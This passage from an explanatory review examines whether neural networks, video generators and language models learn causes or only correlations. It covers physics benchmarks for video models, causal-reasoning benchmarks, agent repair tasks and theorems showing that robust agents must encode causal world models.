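The long-window network had learned something like Kepler's account, while the short-window network had learned something like Newton's. The long-window network also predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the poorer representation of force.

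The short window comes close to supplying the answer in advance. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that sees only the current and previous positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic. The only other term is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew Newton's law has this form. Continuous coordinates and noise are much weaker hints, since they would suit almost any smooth motion. The network learned ellipses with these two changes alone. Even with the short window, it had to learn from the orbits how the force varies with distance.

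Their evidence also differs in kind from that of Vafa and colleagues, because linear readouts don't test whether a network would use a quantity in a new task. They also reveal little if, as Li and colleagues warn, the quantity is already easy to read from the network's input or output. By the formula above, the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear readout could recover the direction and size of the force along each axis from a layer that merely stored those positions. The total strength of the force is not a weighted sum of this kind, so recovering it is better evidence that the network computed it. Because the sun had the same mass in every orbit, the network could not learn how force depends on the sun's mass.

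A sudden push to the planet would help distinguish the two accounts. A network that computes forces from the last two positions would need only two new positions to follow the changed orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would for a while fit a single curve to parts of two different orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn mechanisms will cope better with unfamiliar situations.

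### Gravity and collisions in generated video

Developers increasingly treat video generators as simulators of the physical world, for example so that a robot can predict the results of its actions. A generated video can look convincing even when its physics is wrong, so the newest tests measure the motion. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for relationships that hold whatever the scale of the picture. For instance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, regardless of its speed or the strength of gravity. They tested eight generators on 40 tasks, including free fall, collisions, pendulums and melting ice. The best scored 57.76 out of 100. The score averages how closely the videos agree with the expected physics and includes some credit for visual consistency, so it isn't the share of videos with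 correct physics.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, tested interventions. They built 20 types of everyday scene in a simulator and varied gravity, friction or initial speed while holding the rest fixed. Ten generators received the first frame and a description that included the physical values. The researchers then worked out which values best explained the motion in each generated video, and ran the simulator's own videos through the same measurement as a check:

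| | Best generator on each measure | Simulator's own videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in gravity | 73.5% | 3.6% |
| Error in friction | 68.7% | 1.4% |
| Error in initial speed | 53.5% | 1.1% |
| Rank correlation between requested and measured gravity | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Pairs of objects that start moving in the right order | 54% | 99% |

When the researchers asked the generator MiniMax-H3 for motion under the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, it produced motion that matched a gravity of 11.8, stronger than the Earth's.

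Some scenes came in pairs in which a small change reversed the outcome. In one pair, a book slides into a can, and the can tips onto a shelf only when the book moves faster. The best generator got both outcomes right in 42.1% of the pairs the researchers could judge, but its instructions described the expected outcome. No generator exceeded 12.0% when the instructions left the outcome out. Outcomes alone are also weak evidence about the physics. Among 2,385 results for gravity, 929 had the right outcome with a large error in gravity, while only 48 had the wrong outcome with a small error.

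Part of the difficulty may be connecting a written number with motion. The researchers gave one generator further training on simulated videos and an extra component for reading numbers. Its error in gravity fell from 140.3% to 68.6% or less on types of scene it had not trained on. But better values for gravity, friction and speed did not always lead to better outcomes.

Generators can also represent more than their videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards from existing videos to recover the internal activity that would have produced them. They trained linear readouts on this activity to tell physically possible events from impossible ones. The readouts for the best generator averaged 81.27% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Readouts of the compressed video that the generators take as input did no better than guessing,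 so the distinction came from the generators' own processing. The readouts alone don't show that this information controls the videos.

### Objects that go out of sight

People expect objects to go on existing when something hides them, and infants do so by about three and a half months, according to research reviewed in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 14 video models the first halves of 300 animated scenes to continue. The scenes involved hidden objects, barriers, falls and collisions, and 20 people compared the models' continuations in pairs. Two commercial models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first place. The researchers' own model, trained on 1.5 million clips from the same kinds of scene, came third. It ranked first when a moving screen hid stationary objects but eighth for collisions.

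Even highly ranked models made basic mistakes. In one scene, three cups sit on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable then turns halfway round. The video from Seedance 2.5, which ranked fourth overall, showed the turn correctly but then showed the cup now at the front being lifted, instead of the one with the ball. The ranking is based on which videos people preferred, and doesn't measure how often any model was right or how well adults would do at the same task. The gravity tests compare models with simulations or physical laws, so they don't measure the gap between models and people either.

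Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested whether V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, represents hidden objects. Its encoder turns the visible video into internal features, and its predictor infers the features of the missing parts. They hid the region that a ball was moving through and checked whether the predicted features were closer to those of a scene where the ball was still there or one where it had vanished. At the moment of hiding, the predicted features were closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases. About a quarter of a second later, this had fallen to zero.

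The encoder had kept the information. A linear readout of its features could still detect a ball with at least 91% accuracy three and a half seconds after the ball was shut inside a visible box. The same readout found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed. The result for moving balls depends partly on the set-up. One version of the model kept the ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers hid most of the rest of the picture, as in its original training.

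Brief extra training on artificial scenes with boxes made the predictor keep the ball in its predictions in every test scene of that kind. However, it kept predicting a hidden ball for more than a second even when later frames showed that the ball was gone. The training also raised the model's score on IntPhys, a standard test with pairs of possible and impossible events, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Similar training without the boxes raised it to 94.3%, so a higher score on this test is not by itself evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

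Tests like IntPhys usually count a model as correct if its prediction error is larger for the impossible event, as though the error measured surprise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, checked this with V-JEPA 2 and a falling ball. The ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stopped or kept falling:

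| | Solid platform | Opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball stops | Possible, higher error | Impossible, higher error |
| Ball keeps falling | Impossible, lower error | Possible, lower error |

The average error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not stopping was possible. If the test had used only the opening, the model would have seemed to understand that unsupported objects fall. When the researchers used a single error threshold to classify events as impossible, the model scored 80.7% with the opening and 27.1% with the platform.

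Results from reading out the model's features also depend on the choice of readout. Hristov and colleagues found that a linear readout of V-JEPA 2 could distinguish possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy on IntPhys 2, a harder version of the test. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 41.2% for a linear readout and 78.4% for a more powerful one that combines information across time. All of its scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a very small test set. The more powerful readout may also have computed some of the answers itself.

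## Do language models grasp everyday cause and effect?

A language model that names the right cause may have read the answer, worked it out from other facts or found it by experiment. Researchers test these abilities separately, though a model can sometimes pass a test of one by using another. Most of the tests measure what a model can state, so they don't show whether it uses that knowledge when it acts.

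### Recalling known causes

One short recall question is "Does altitude influence temperature, or does temperature influence altitude?" Altitude influences temperature, since the air usually gets colder as one climbs, but heating a valley doesn't change its altitude. A scientist might work this out from measurements in many towns, but a language model can recall the answer because encyclopaedias state it.

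Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models only repeat causal statements. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observations without assumptions can't settle what an intervention would do. Training text looks like pure observation, yet models often answer causal questions correctly. They argue that this is possible because the text itself contains causal facts. A model can learn that "altitude" and "temperature" tend to appear in sentences where the first causes the second, just as it learns any other pattern in words. It would learn false causal statements in the same way, which would explain why its answers are sometimes wrong.

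Part of this argument is about definitions, since Zečević and colleagues reserve the word "understanding" for learning from measurements. Researchers can test the other part, which is the prediction that models should do well on causal relations that many texts describe and badly on new ones.

Early evaluations could not distinguish causal reasoning from recall. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on causal discovery, counterfactuals and the causes of events. Studies of this kind treated the model as a store of knowledge, giving it the names of the variables but no data about them. Models often appeared to beat statistical methods that did analyse the data, but the test graphs had been public since the 1990s, so the models may have memorised them.

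Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, checked whether models had memorised these graphs. Given only a graph's name and variables, a model reproduced every arrow of three small, well-known graphs. On four graphs published after its training, it got no arrows right. When the researchers instead used a method that builds the graph step by step, the F1 score was 0.93 on a famous medical graph and 0.54 on a new one about Alzheimer's disease. F1 combines the share of the model's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds.

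The drop supports the parrot argument, but 0.54 is well above zero, so the model could apply some general medical knowledge to a graph it had not seen. The new graph was also harder to match, because the five experts behind it disagreed substantially and it kept any arrow that two of them supported. Adding statistical evidence from data raised the score to 0.67. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may have been trained on the "new" graphs, so a fair test of them would need more recently published graphs.

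### Working out causes from correlations

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) built Corr2Cause, a set of just over 200,000 questions that use letters as variables so that a model has no facts about them to recall. In a simple example, a closed system has three variables, A, B and C, with no hidden causes. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The task is to decide whether it follows that A directly causes C.

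Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. Then A causes C, as long as influences never cancel out exactly. If C influenced A or B, then A and B would correlate too, so the only possible graph has arrows from A and B to C, as with two dice and their total. Now suppose that all three variables correlate, but A and B become independent once C is known. The influence could run from A through C to B, from B through C to A, or from C to both. A causes C only in the first of these graphs, and the benchmark counts a conclusion as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits, so the conclusion that A causes C no longer follows.

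Jin and colleagues tested 17 models in 2023, and all scored close to chance. Further training on the questions helped, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports an early F1 score of 29.1 out of 100 for GPT-4.

Newer models do much better. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) gave several of them instructions for a standard procedure that removes impossible links and then works out the directions of the rest. They compared having the models answer directly with having them write out the causal graph first. Answering "yes" to every question would score about 27 on their measure.

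| Model | Answers directly | Writes out the graph first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 |

The weakness to new wording has also largely disappeared. In a single run, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.0 on the original questions, 72.3 with renamed variables and 75.4 with reworded conclusions. Most of its remaining errors came from building the causal graph rather than reading it. On one question with five variables, it wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning but wrongly removed a link between A and D, so it missed that D was a common effect of A and C.

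A model that could only repeat causal facts would not get these scores, since the questions contain no facts to repeat. But the prompt specified which procedure to follow, so the results show only that the models can carry out the inference when instructed. They don't show that the models would do so without being told the procedure, for example when given a newspaper report of a correlation.

### Causal questions with numbers

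Jin also led CLadder, another benchmark from 2023. According to *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), it has 10,112 yes/no questions on association, intervention and counterfactuals. Each question describes a causal graph, gives some probabilities and asks for a conclusion, such as whether an action would make an outcome more likely. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, the question is meant to supply everything the model needs, so the benchmark tests whether a model can do a calculation.

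The first models tested on CLadder scored slightly above chance, and current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that this is causal reasoning. Many questions about interventions give the probability of the outcome with and without the supposed cause. A model can almost always answer these correctly by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This rule would fail for shorts and ice cream, where the two numbers differ but the intervention has no effect. CLadder evidently contains few such cases.

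Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, and it scored 87%. Removing the description of the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the scores of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed numbers essential to the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to almost 0%.

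They conclude that the models have probably learned the patterns of CLadder's question generator from copies of it in their training data. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check the data. A competent person without the graph would also compare the two numbers and usually be right, so the small drop shows mainly that the questions rarely need the graph. The models' sensitivity to a single irrelevant word is better evidence against sound reasoning.

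Clarke and colleagues also report that leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar test where chance is 50%. This conflicts with the scores of 58% to 70% that Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report for much smaller models in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*. The discrepancy seems more likely to come from how the two teams posed the questions than from a real advantage for the small models.

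Using invented words made almost no difference to models' scores on the CLadder benchmark in the original tests, but a change of format can matter more. Dai and colleagues wrote some causal problems in symbols and others of the same kind as everyday stories. Qwen3-8B solved 35.4% of the symbolic problems but only 19.8% of the stories. It may be able to do the calculation but fail to recognise when a story requires it. Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025, though, and the best current models can do well on causal questions that require data analysis. In one set of results from *CausalDS* (2026), GPT-6 passed all 51 tasks about interventions, while a Gemini model passed 62.7%.

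### Which objects switch on the machine?

Psychologists have long tested causal learning with a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects on it. The player has to work out which objects are "blickets" and how they activate the machine. In one version, two of the four objects are blickets, and depending on the rule, either one is enough to switch on the machine or both must be on it at once.

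Suppose objects 2 and 4 are the blickets. If either one is enough to light the machine, a player can identify both by trying each of the four objects alone. If both are needed, the machine stays off in all four of those tests. But the player could instead leave out one object at a time. The machine would then stay off only when 2 or 4 was missing, so four tests would again be enough. The "both" rule is therefore no harder to find in principle, but it takes longer for players who begin with single objects, as people often do.

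Adults also tend to assume that any one object is enough. In earlier studies, they made this assumption even when the evidence supported the "both" rule, which preschool children inferred more readily. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) suspected that adults did badly partly because the experimenters had chosen the evidence for them. They let 102 adults run their own tests, half with each rule, and gave six language models the same task. The table shows how often the adults and each model found both the right objects and the right rule.

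| | Both objects needed | Either object enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 46% |

Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally fell short of the top human players when both objects were needed. But they defined top players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult and used a similar number of tests when it succeeded, about 10 compared with 11. Each model had only 24 trials per rule (six arrangements repeated four times), so small differences between models mean little. None of these models is among the strongest available now.

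Every model did worse when both objects were needed. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found the same tendency in language model agents and compared it to the bias in adults. The models may have learned this bias from text written by adults, but the gap could also arise because they start with single objects. About half of the adults who failed on the "both" rule had chosen the right rule but the wrong objects, so a bias towards the other rule can't explain all their failures.

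People did better when they chose their own tests. When both objects were needed, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. Another group chose tests but saw the results of another player's tests, and 12% succeeded.

The table can't include children's results because children took a slightly different test. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children who explored a machine freely took about 12 actions with either rule. The researchers didn't ask them to name the rule, because children find such questions hard to answer.

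### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had fallen. An agent could adjust about 25 controls and had 15 experiments to find a repair. The controls had realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so the agent could not rely on recalled knowledge. Some controls improved the reported output without improving the real output, and some correlations pointed in the wrong direction.

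Agents had to make a repair that achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause correctly. GPT-6 Astra did both in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Counting only the repair, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 53% of cases, barely more than the 51% for a simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. Correlations were therefore a useful starting point when followed by experiments.

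In some of the systems, as in the "both" rule, two controls worked mainly in combination. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of these and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 3%. When two independent faults each caused part of the loss, no model repaired more than 6% of those systems, and agents rarely proposed a remedy for both. Even the GPT-6 models often missed the right dose or a second control, though they tested the right controls in the helpful direction about 90% of the time.

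### Does stated knowledge guide action?

Cercola and colleagues' driving model is the closest example of a model that explains a situation correctly but acts on something correlated with the cause. It wrote that the car should stop but planned mostly from the car's recent motion. To find the same failure in a language model agent, researchers would have to ask it about a causal relation and then give it a task in which the cause and a correlate call for different actions.

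Chen and colleagues asked models to repair failing systems. They also gave the models questions that named the causal effect to investigate, and let them collect data to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of these questions correctly but repaired almost none of the systems. It tried a control that acted on the real cause, by itself, in 57% of the systems, but tried a complete working repair in only 6%. Many of its failures therefore look like poor searching, and they don't show that it trusted a correlate over a cause it had already identified.

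Only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation, so agents often found a repair that worked without being able to say why. In about a third of the failed attempts at questions that named the effect, the agent had already produced strong evidence for the right answer but didn't use it correctly. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the repair task, counting the explanation, rose from 41% to 56% when it could see the full history of its work instead of only its own notes and the latest result.

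What a model writes can also affect its answer. After a model had drawn a graph for a Corr2Cause question, Sun and colleagues hid the question and replaced the graph with one that reversed the correct conclusion. The model's answer followed the new graph in 90% of cases. But the model had no other information to use, whereas an agent at work usually has many other cues.

Dai and colleagues left the other cues in place, altered a model's reasoning partway through, and checked whether the rest of the reasoning and the answer followed from the change. On medical questions, Qwen3-4B's reasoning and answer did so in only 31.2% of cases, but this rose to 94.6% after training on varied causal problems. The questions were not specifically about causes, so the result concerns how far written reasoning guides an answer in general.

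### Spurious patterns in stored memories

Many agents save records of past tasks and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new one. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives the example of an agent doing chores in a simulated home. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The type of task is a common cause of what the agent retrieves and what it should do. But the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one, even if the new task is to cool something.

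*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested four memory systems, each with three language models, on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. Memory improved performance on the ordinary tasks. But when the records contained a spurious pattern, memory made the agents much more likely to follow it, because the systems use the same measure of similarity to retrieve both useful and misleading records. The problem was usually worst when the records omitted the common cause behind the pattern, such as a user's unstated preference.

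A stored mistake can also reinforce itself, because an agent that acts on a misleading record saves what it did and may later retrieve the new record as further evidence. This resembles the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described, where a model treats its own choices as information about the world. In the memory experiments, a single misleading record could affect decisions several steps later, although performance sometimes partly recovered.

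These results concern how the agents used their knowledge. The researchers did not ask the agents whether a microwave in an old record is a reason to use one now, and an agent might well have answered correctly. The researchers also reduced the problem without training the language models further, by changing how the memory systems stored and ranked records. The models then relied less on the misleading patterns, although what they had learned stayed the same.

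## Must a model that copes with change have learned the causes?

Most of the models described so far went wrong when circumstances changed. If a model kept doing well however they changed, it would be natural to conclude that it had learned the causes. The good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that at least one of the best possible controllers of a system always responds to a given state in the same way, and that response could be the same for every state. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a good controller must contain a model of the system it controls, although it is often cited as proof of this.

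In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result closer to the popular claim. Informally, an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. Regret is how far an agent's expected utility (average score) falls short of the best achievable. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on these patients, so making good decisions requires knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

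### The exact statement

Let G be the true causal graph, P the true probabilities and σ a shift. Suppose that for every shift in a set Σ, the agent's policy π_σ satisfies

E[U | π_σ] ≥ max E[U | π] − δ,

where U is the utility, δ is the largest regret allowed, and the maximum is over all policies π in the shifted environment. Then for almost all decision tasks, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model. Each probability in this model, for a variable given its direct causes, is within γ(δ) of the true one. The error γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With zero regret, the recovered graph is exactly right. With some regret, it may lack arrows for weak influences.

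The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Σ contains every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f ignores all other variables. Examples are fixing a lamp at "on", moving an object one metre to the left, or swapping true and false. The agent must cope with such changes to every variable, including those it can't observe, and with losing some of its own inputs.
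- The agent knows which shift has occurred, and adapts without retraining.
- The agent's decision affects its score but not the environment. Classifying a picture satisfies this condition, but driving a car does not.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The list of variables includes all common causes, and each variable takes finitely many values.
- Whoever recovers the model knows the utility function.

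"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might affect the spread of the score but not its average. No shift in that variable would change the best decision, so we could learn nothing about it from the agent's decisions.

The recovered model includes everything that affects the utility, even clues that affect it only because the agent observes them. A camera-based classifier that predicted whether a driver was about to brake, with the dashboard lamp in view, would need to have learned what turns the lamp on.

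### How decisions reveal probabilities

Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a variable Y that is either 0 or 1, and nothing for a wrong guess. Left alone, Y is 1 with probability p, which is above one half but unknown to the observer. The observer now forces Y to 0 with probability q, and tells the agent the value of q. A guess of 1 is then right with probability (1 − q)p, so the best guess switches from 1 to 0 when

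(1 − q)p = 1/2.

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The observer has learned the probability without ever seeing Y.

The same method can reveal causes. In the sunny town from the earlier example, people buy ice cream with probability 0.575 whether or not someone makes them wear shorts. An agent guessing whether a person will buy ice cream should therefore switch from "yes" to "no" when the observer blocks 13% of purchases in either case. In the rival town, where shorts cause purchases, the agent should switch at about 40% if everyone has to wear shorts, and should guess "no" from the start if nobody can wear them. An agent that adapts perfectly therefore behaves differently in the two towns, even though their records of clothing and purchases are identical.

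The proof then works backwards from the utility, one variable at a time. If the observer makes every day sunny, the agent switches when 44% of purchases are blocked, which gives a purchase probability of 0.9. A similar test gives 0.25 for dull days. When the weather is left alone, the overall probability is 0.575, so the share of sunny days s must satisfy

0.9s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.575,

which gives s = 0.5. Neither the observer nor the agent has had to look at the sky.

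An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. In the guessing game, if its regret is at most δ, the observer's estimate of p lies between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ). With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the range is 0.76 to 0.84. Richens and Everitt simulated this in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables. Even when the regret allowed was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, they recovered the correct causal graph about 90% of the time, whereas guessing would be right half the time. The simulated agents followed a formula and had not been trained.

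*Proof explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a commentary, argues that the proof for imperfect agents needs three further assumptions. The agent must not choose at random, its regret must be low in every situation it can observe and not just on average, and its switching points must be simple shifts of the best agent's. The second seems the most important in practice, because an agent can have low average regret even if it always makes the wrong decision in a situation that arises one time in a thousand. Its policy may then contain little information about the causes that matter in that situation.

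The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the agent is told about the shift. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes adapting easier, so an agent without this help needs at least the same knowledge. But without it, the agent may be unable to adapt. The guesser, for example, has no inputs, so it can't adapt to q unless it is given q. A deployed model usually has to detect a change from its own inputs, and if it can't do this reliably, it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

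### Agents that change their environment

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the result to agents whose actions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It gets a reward if the grass is wet but is penalised for using water, so its decision affects its score partly by wetting the grass.

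The workshop version covers only agents with zero regret. It also requires the observer to know the immediate effects of the agent's decision in advance. In the sprinkler example, the observer could recover how the month affects rain, but would already have to know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. This requirement is weaker for tasks that unfold over time. There, the method can recover how an action affects the next step, which is closer to what a driving model must learn about braking.

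Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that face new goals instead of new environments. The agent sees the full state of a fixed environment, in which every state is reachable from every other. It receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The researchers proved that its policy determines the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action, with an error of at most

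√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches goals. For example, a robot is about to push a stiff door 100 times, and the door opens on 70% of pushes on average. Before it starts, the robot must commit to one of two goals, that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. As k rises, a competent robot switches from the second goal to the first at around 70. By the formula, the choices of a perfect agent that can handle goals of 101 steps reveal the door's probability of opening to within 0.065. The choices of an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible reveal it to within 0.09.

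Agents that pursue only immediate results need no model of their environment. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy that contains no information about the environment's probabilities. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

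Coping with new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose pressing a pedal makes a car slow down and a lamp come on at the same moment. An agent that knows this can plan well without knowing whether the lamp slows the car, but it would need to know that if a mechanic might disconnect the lamp. So although the 2025 theorem has conditions that are easier to meet, it can't replace the 2024 one.

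Two papers relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of the environment and agents that choose partly at random, though random choices make the recovered model less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals. Each goal is a bet between two outcomes. If one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate can choose the worse bet at most 15% of the time. If the bets win 51% and 49% of the time, the same agent could always choose the worse one, so it need not have learned the difference.

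Nayebi also proved that an agent that sees only part of its environment must remember enough to distinguish histories with clearly different prospects, if the goals test that difference. But even perfect performance on these goals doesn't generally settle counterfactual questions. For example, if half of all patients would recover with a drug and half would recover without it, the two halves could be the same patients or different ones.

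### What does not follow

These theorems assume an agent that already copes with change, so they don't show that ordinary training produces one. In fact, the 2024 theorem implies that training on purely observational data, here the records of clothing and purchases, can't guarantee an agent that adapts correctly in both the sunny town and its rival. Richens and Everitt similarly note that a classifier must know whether inputs cause labels or labels cause inputs to cope with shifts in both, and that the training data may not be enough to determine this. They suggest that training across many environments gives a network an incentive to learn causes, but that this doesn't help if the data can't identify them.

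A network also need not compute with the model that an observer can recover from its behaviour. A program for the guessing game could store only the instruction "guess 1 until q reaches 0.375". An observer could work out from its guesses that p is 0.8, but the program never calculates or uses that number. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. In the terms used earlier, the theorems assume correct reliance and show that the agent's behaviour contains information about causes. They don't show that a readout would find a representation of the causes inside the network, or that the model could state them.

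However, storing every answer becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 20 two-valued variables, each of which can be left alone, forced to 0 or forced to 1, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, not counting mixtures. A network that handled them all would need some compact method, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. This is a reasonable argument about network size, but it isn't part of the proof.

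The result also does not show that a network uses human concepts. The observer chooses the variables and describes each shift in terms of them. An agent could respond correctly to every change in "sun" while internally tracking glare, temperature and shadows. Nayebi offers some support for shared concepts. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tasks and keep no unnecessary distinctions, they must divide up situations in the same way, although they may encode the divisions differently. But people and networks rarely learn from the same tasks, and there is little reason to think either keeps only the distinctions it needs.

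Finally, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has the intended goal. An agent rewarded for wrong guesses would switch at the same value of q, in the opposite direction, and p would be just as easy to recover. Richens and Everitt also proved that a good enough causal model lets an agent find low-regret policies for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. An agent can therefore have correct beliefs about causes and use them to pursue the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt hope people can extract causal models from capable systems and use them to make those systems safer, but their method requires knowing the agent's utility function, which its developers may be unsure about.

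### Coping with only a few changes

Tests of real models cover far fewer shifts than the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full causal model. They also accept that assumptions and heuristics unrelated to causes may be enough to perform well in many real tasks.

Suppose an agent in the guessing game follows the rule "guess 0 only if Y is forced at least half the time", which ignores p. When p is 0.8, the rule gives the best guess at q = 0, 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent would pass all three tests. The rule fails only when q is between 0.375 and 0.5, where the agent guesses 1 although 0 is more likely. Just below 0.5, guessing 1 is right about 40% of the time and guessing 0 about 60%.

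The three tests still rule out environments where p is below two thirds, because guessing 1 is best at q = 0.25 only if p is at least that high. More tests between 0.25 and 0.5 would narrow the range further, but no number of tests above 0.5 would. The choice of tests therefore matters more than how many there are. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

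Engineers might test a driving model by disconnecting the dashboard lamp, leaving it on, or making it flash at random. A model that drove well in all three cases would show that it can drive without relying on the lamp. It might still be copying the car's recent motion, as many models trained by imitation do, and changing the lamp would not reveal this. Pairs of scenes with and without an obstacle, like those Cercola and colleagues built, could reveal it.

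## How can reliance on the wrong cause be detected?

Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, which they collected along with the training data but did not train on. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but it is a poor test for reliance on the wrong cause, because the held-out data contain the same correlations as the training data. In the invented driving recording, the rule "brake when the light is on" was right in 99.6% of frames, and it would do about as well on another recording from the same car.

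### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that models with similar held-out scores can behave differently on other tests. The researchers trained sets of models with the same design, data and procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They then compared the models on stress tests. Some tests scored subgroups separately, some used data from a changed setting, and some altered one detail of an input to see whether the output changed.

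*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D’Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that fifty image classifiers all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Their scores on some sets of blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted pictures varied by orders of magnitude more than their scores on the ordinary ones. A good score on one kind of corruption did not guarantee a good score on another, so engineers could not have found the best model with a single stress test. Models pretrained on 300 million pictures showed a similar pattern when only the random seed for the last stage of training changed.

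The random seed also affected how well medical models for detecting eye disease worked with a new type of camera, and how well models for skin conditions worked on different skin types. In models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records, it affected how much the predictions relied on the patient's physiology and how much on the way the hospital operated. The seed could also affect how much language models relied on the link between gender and occupation.

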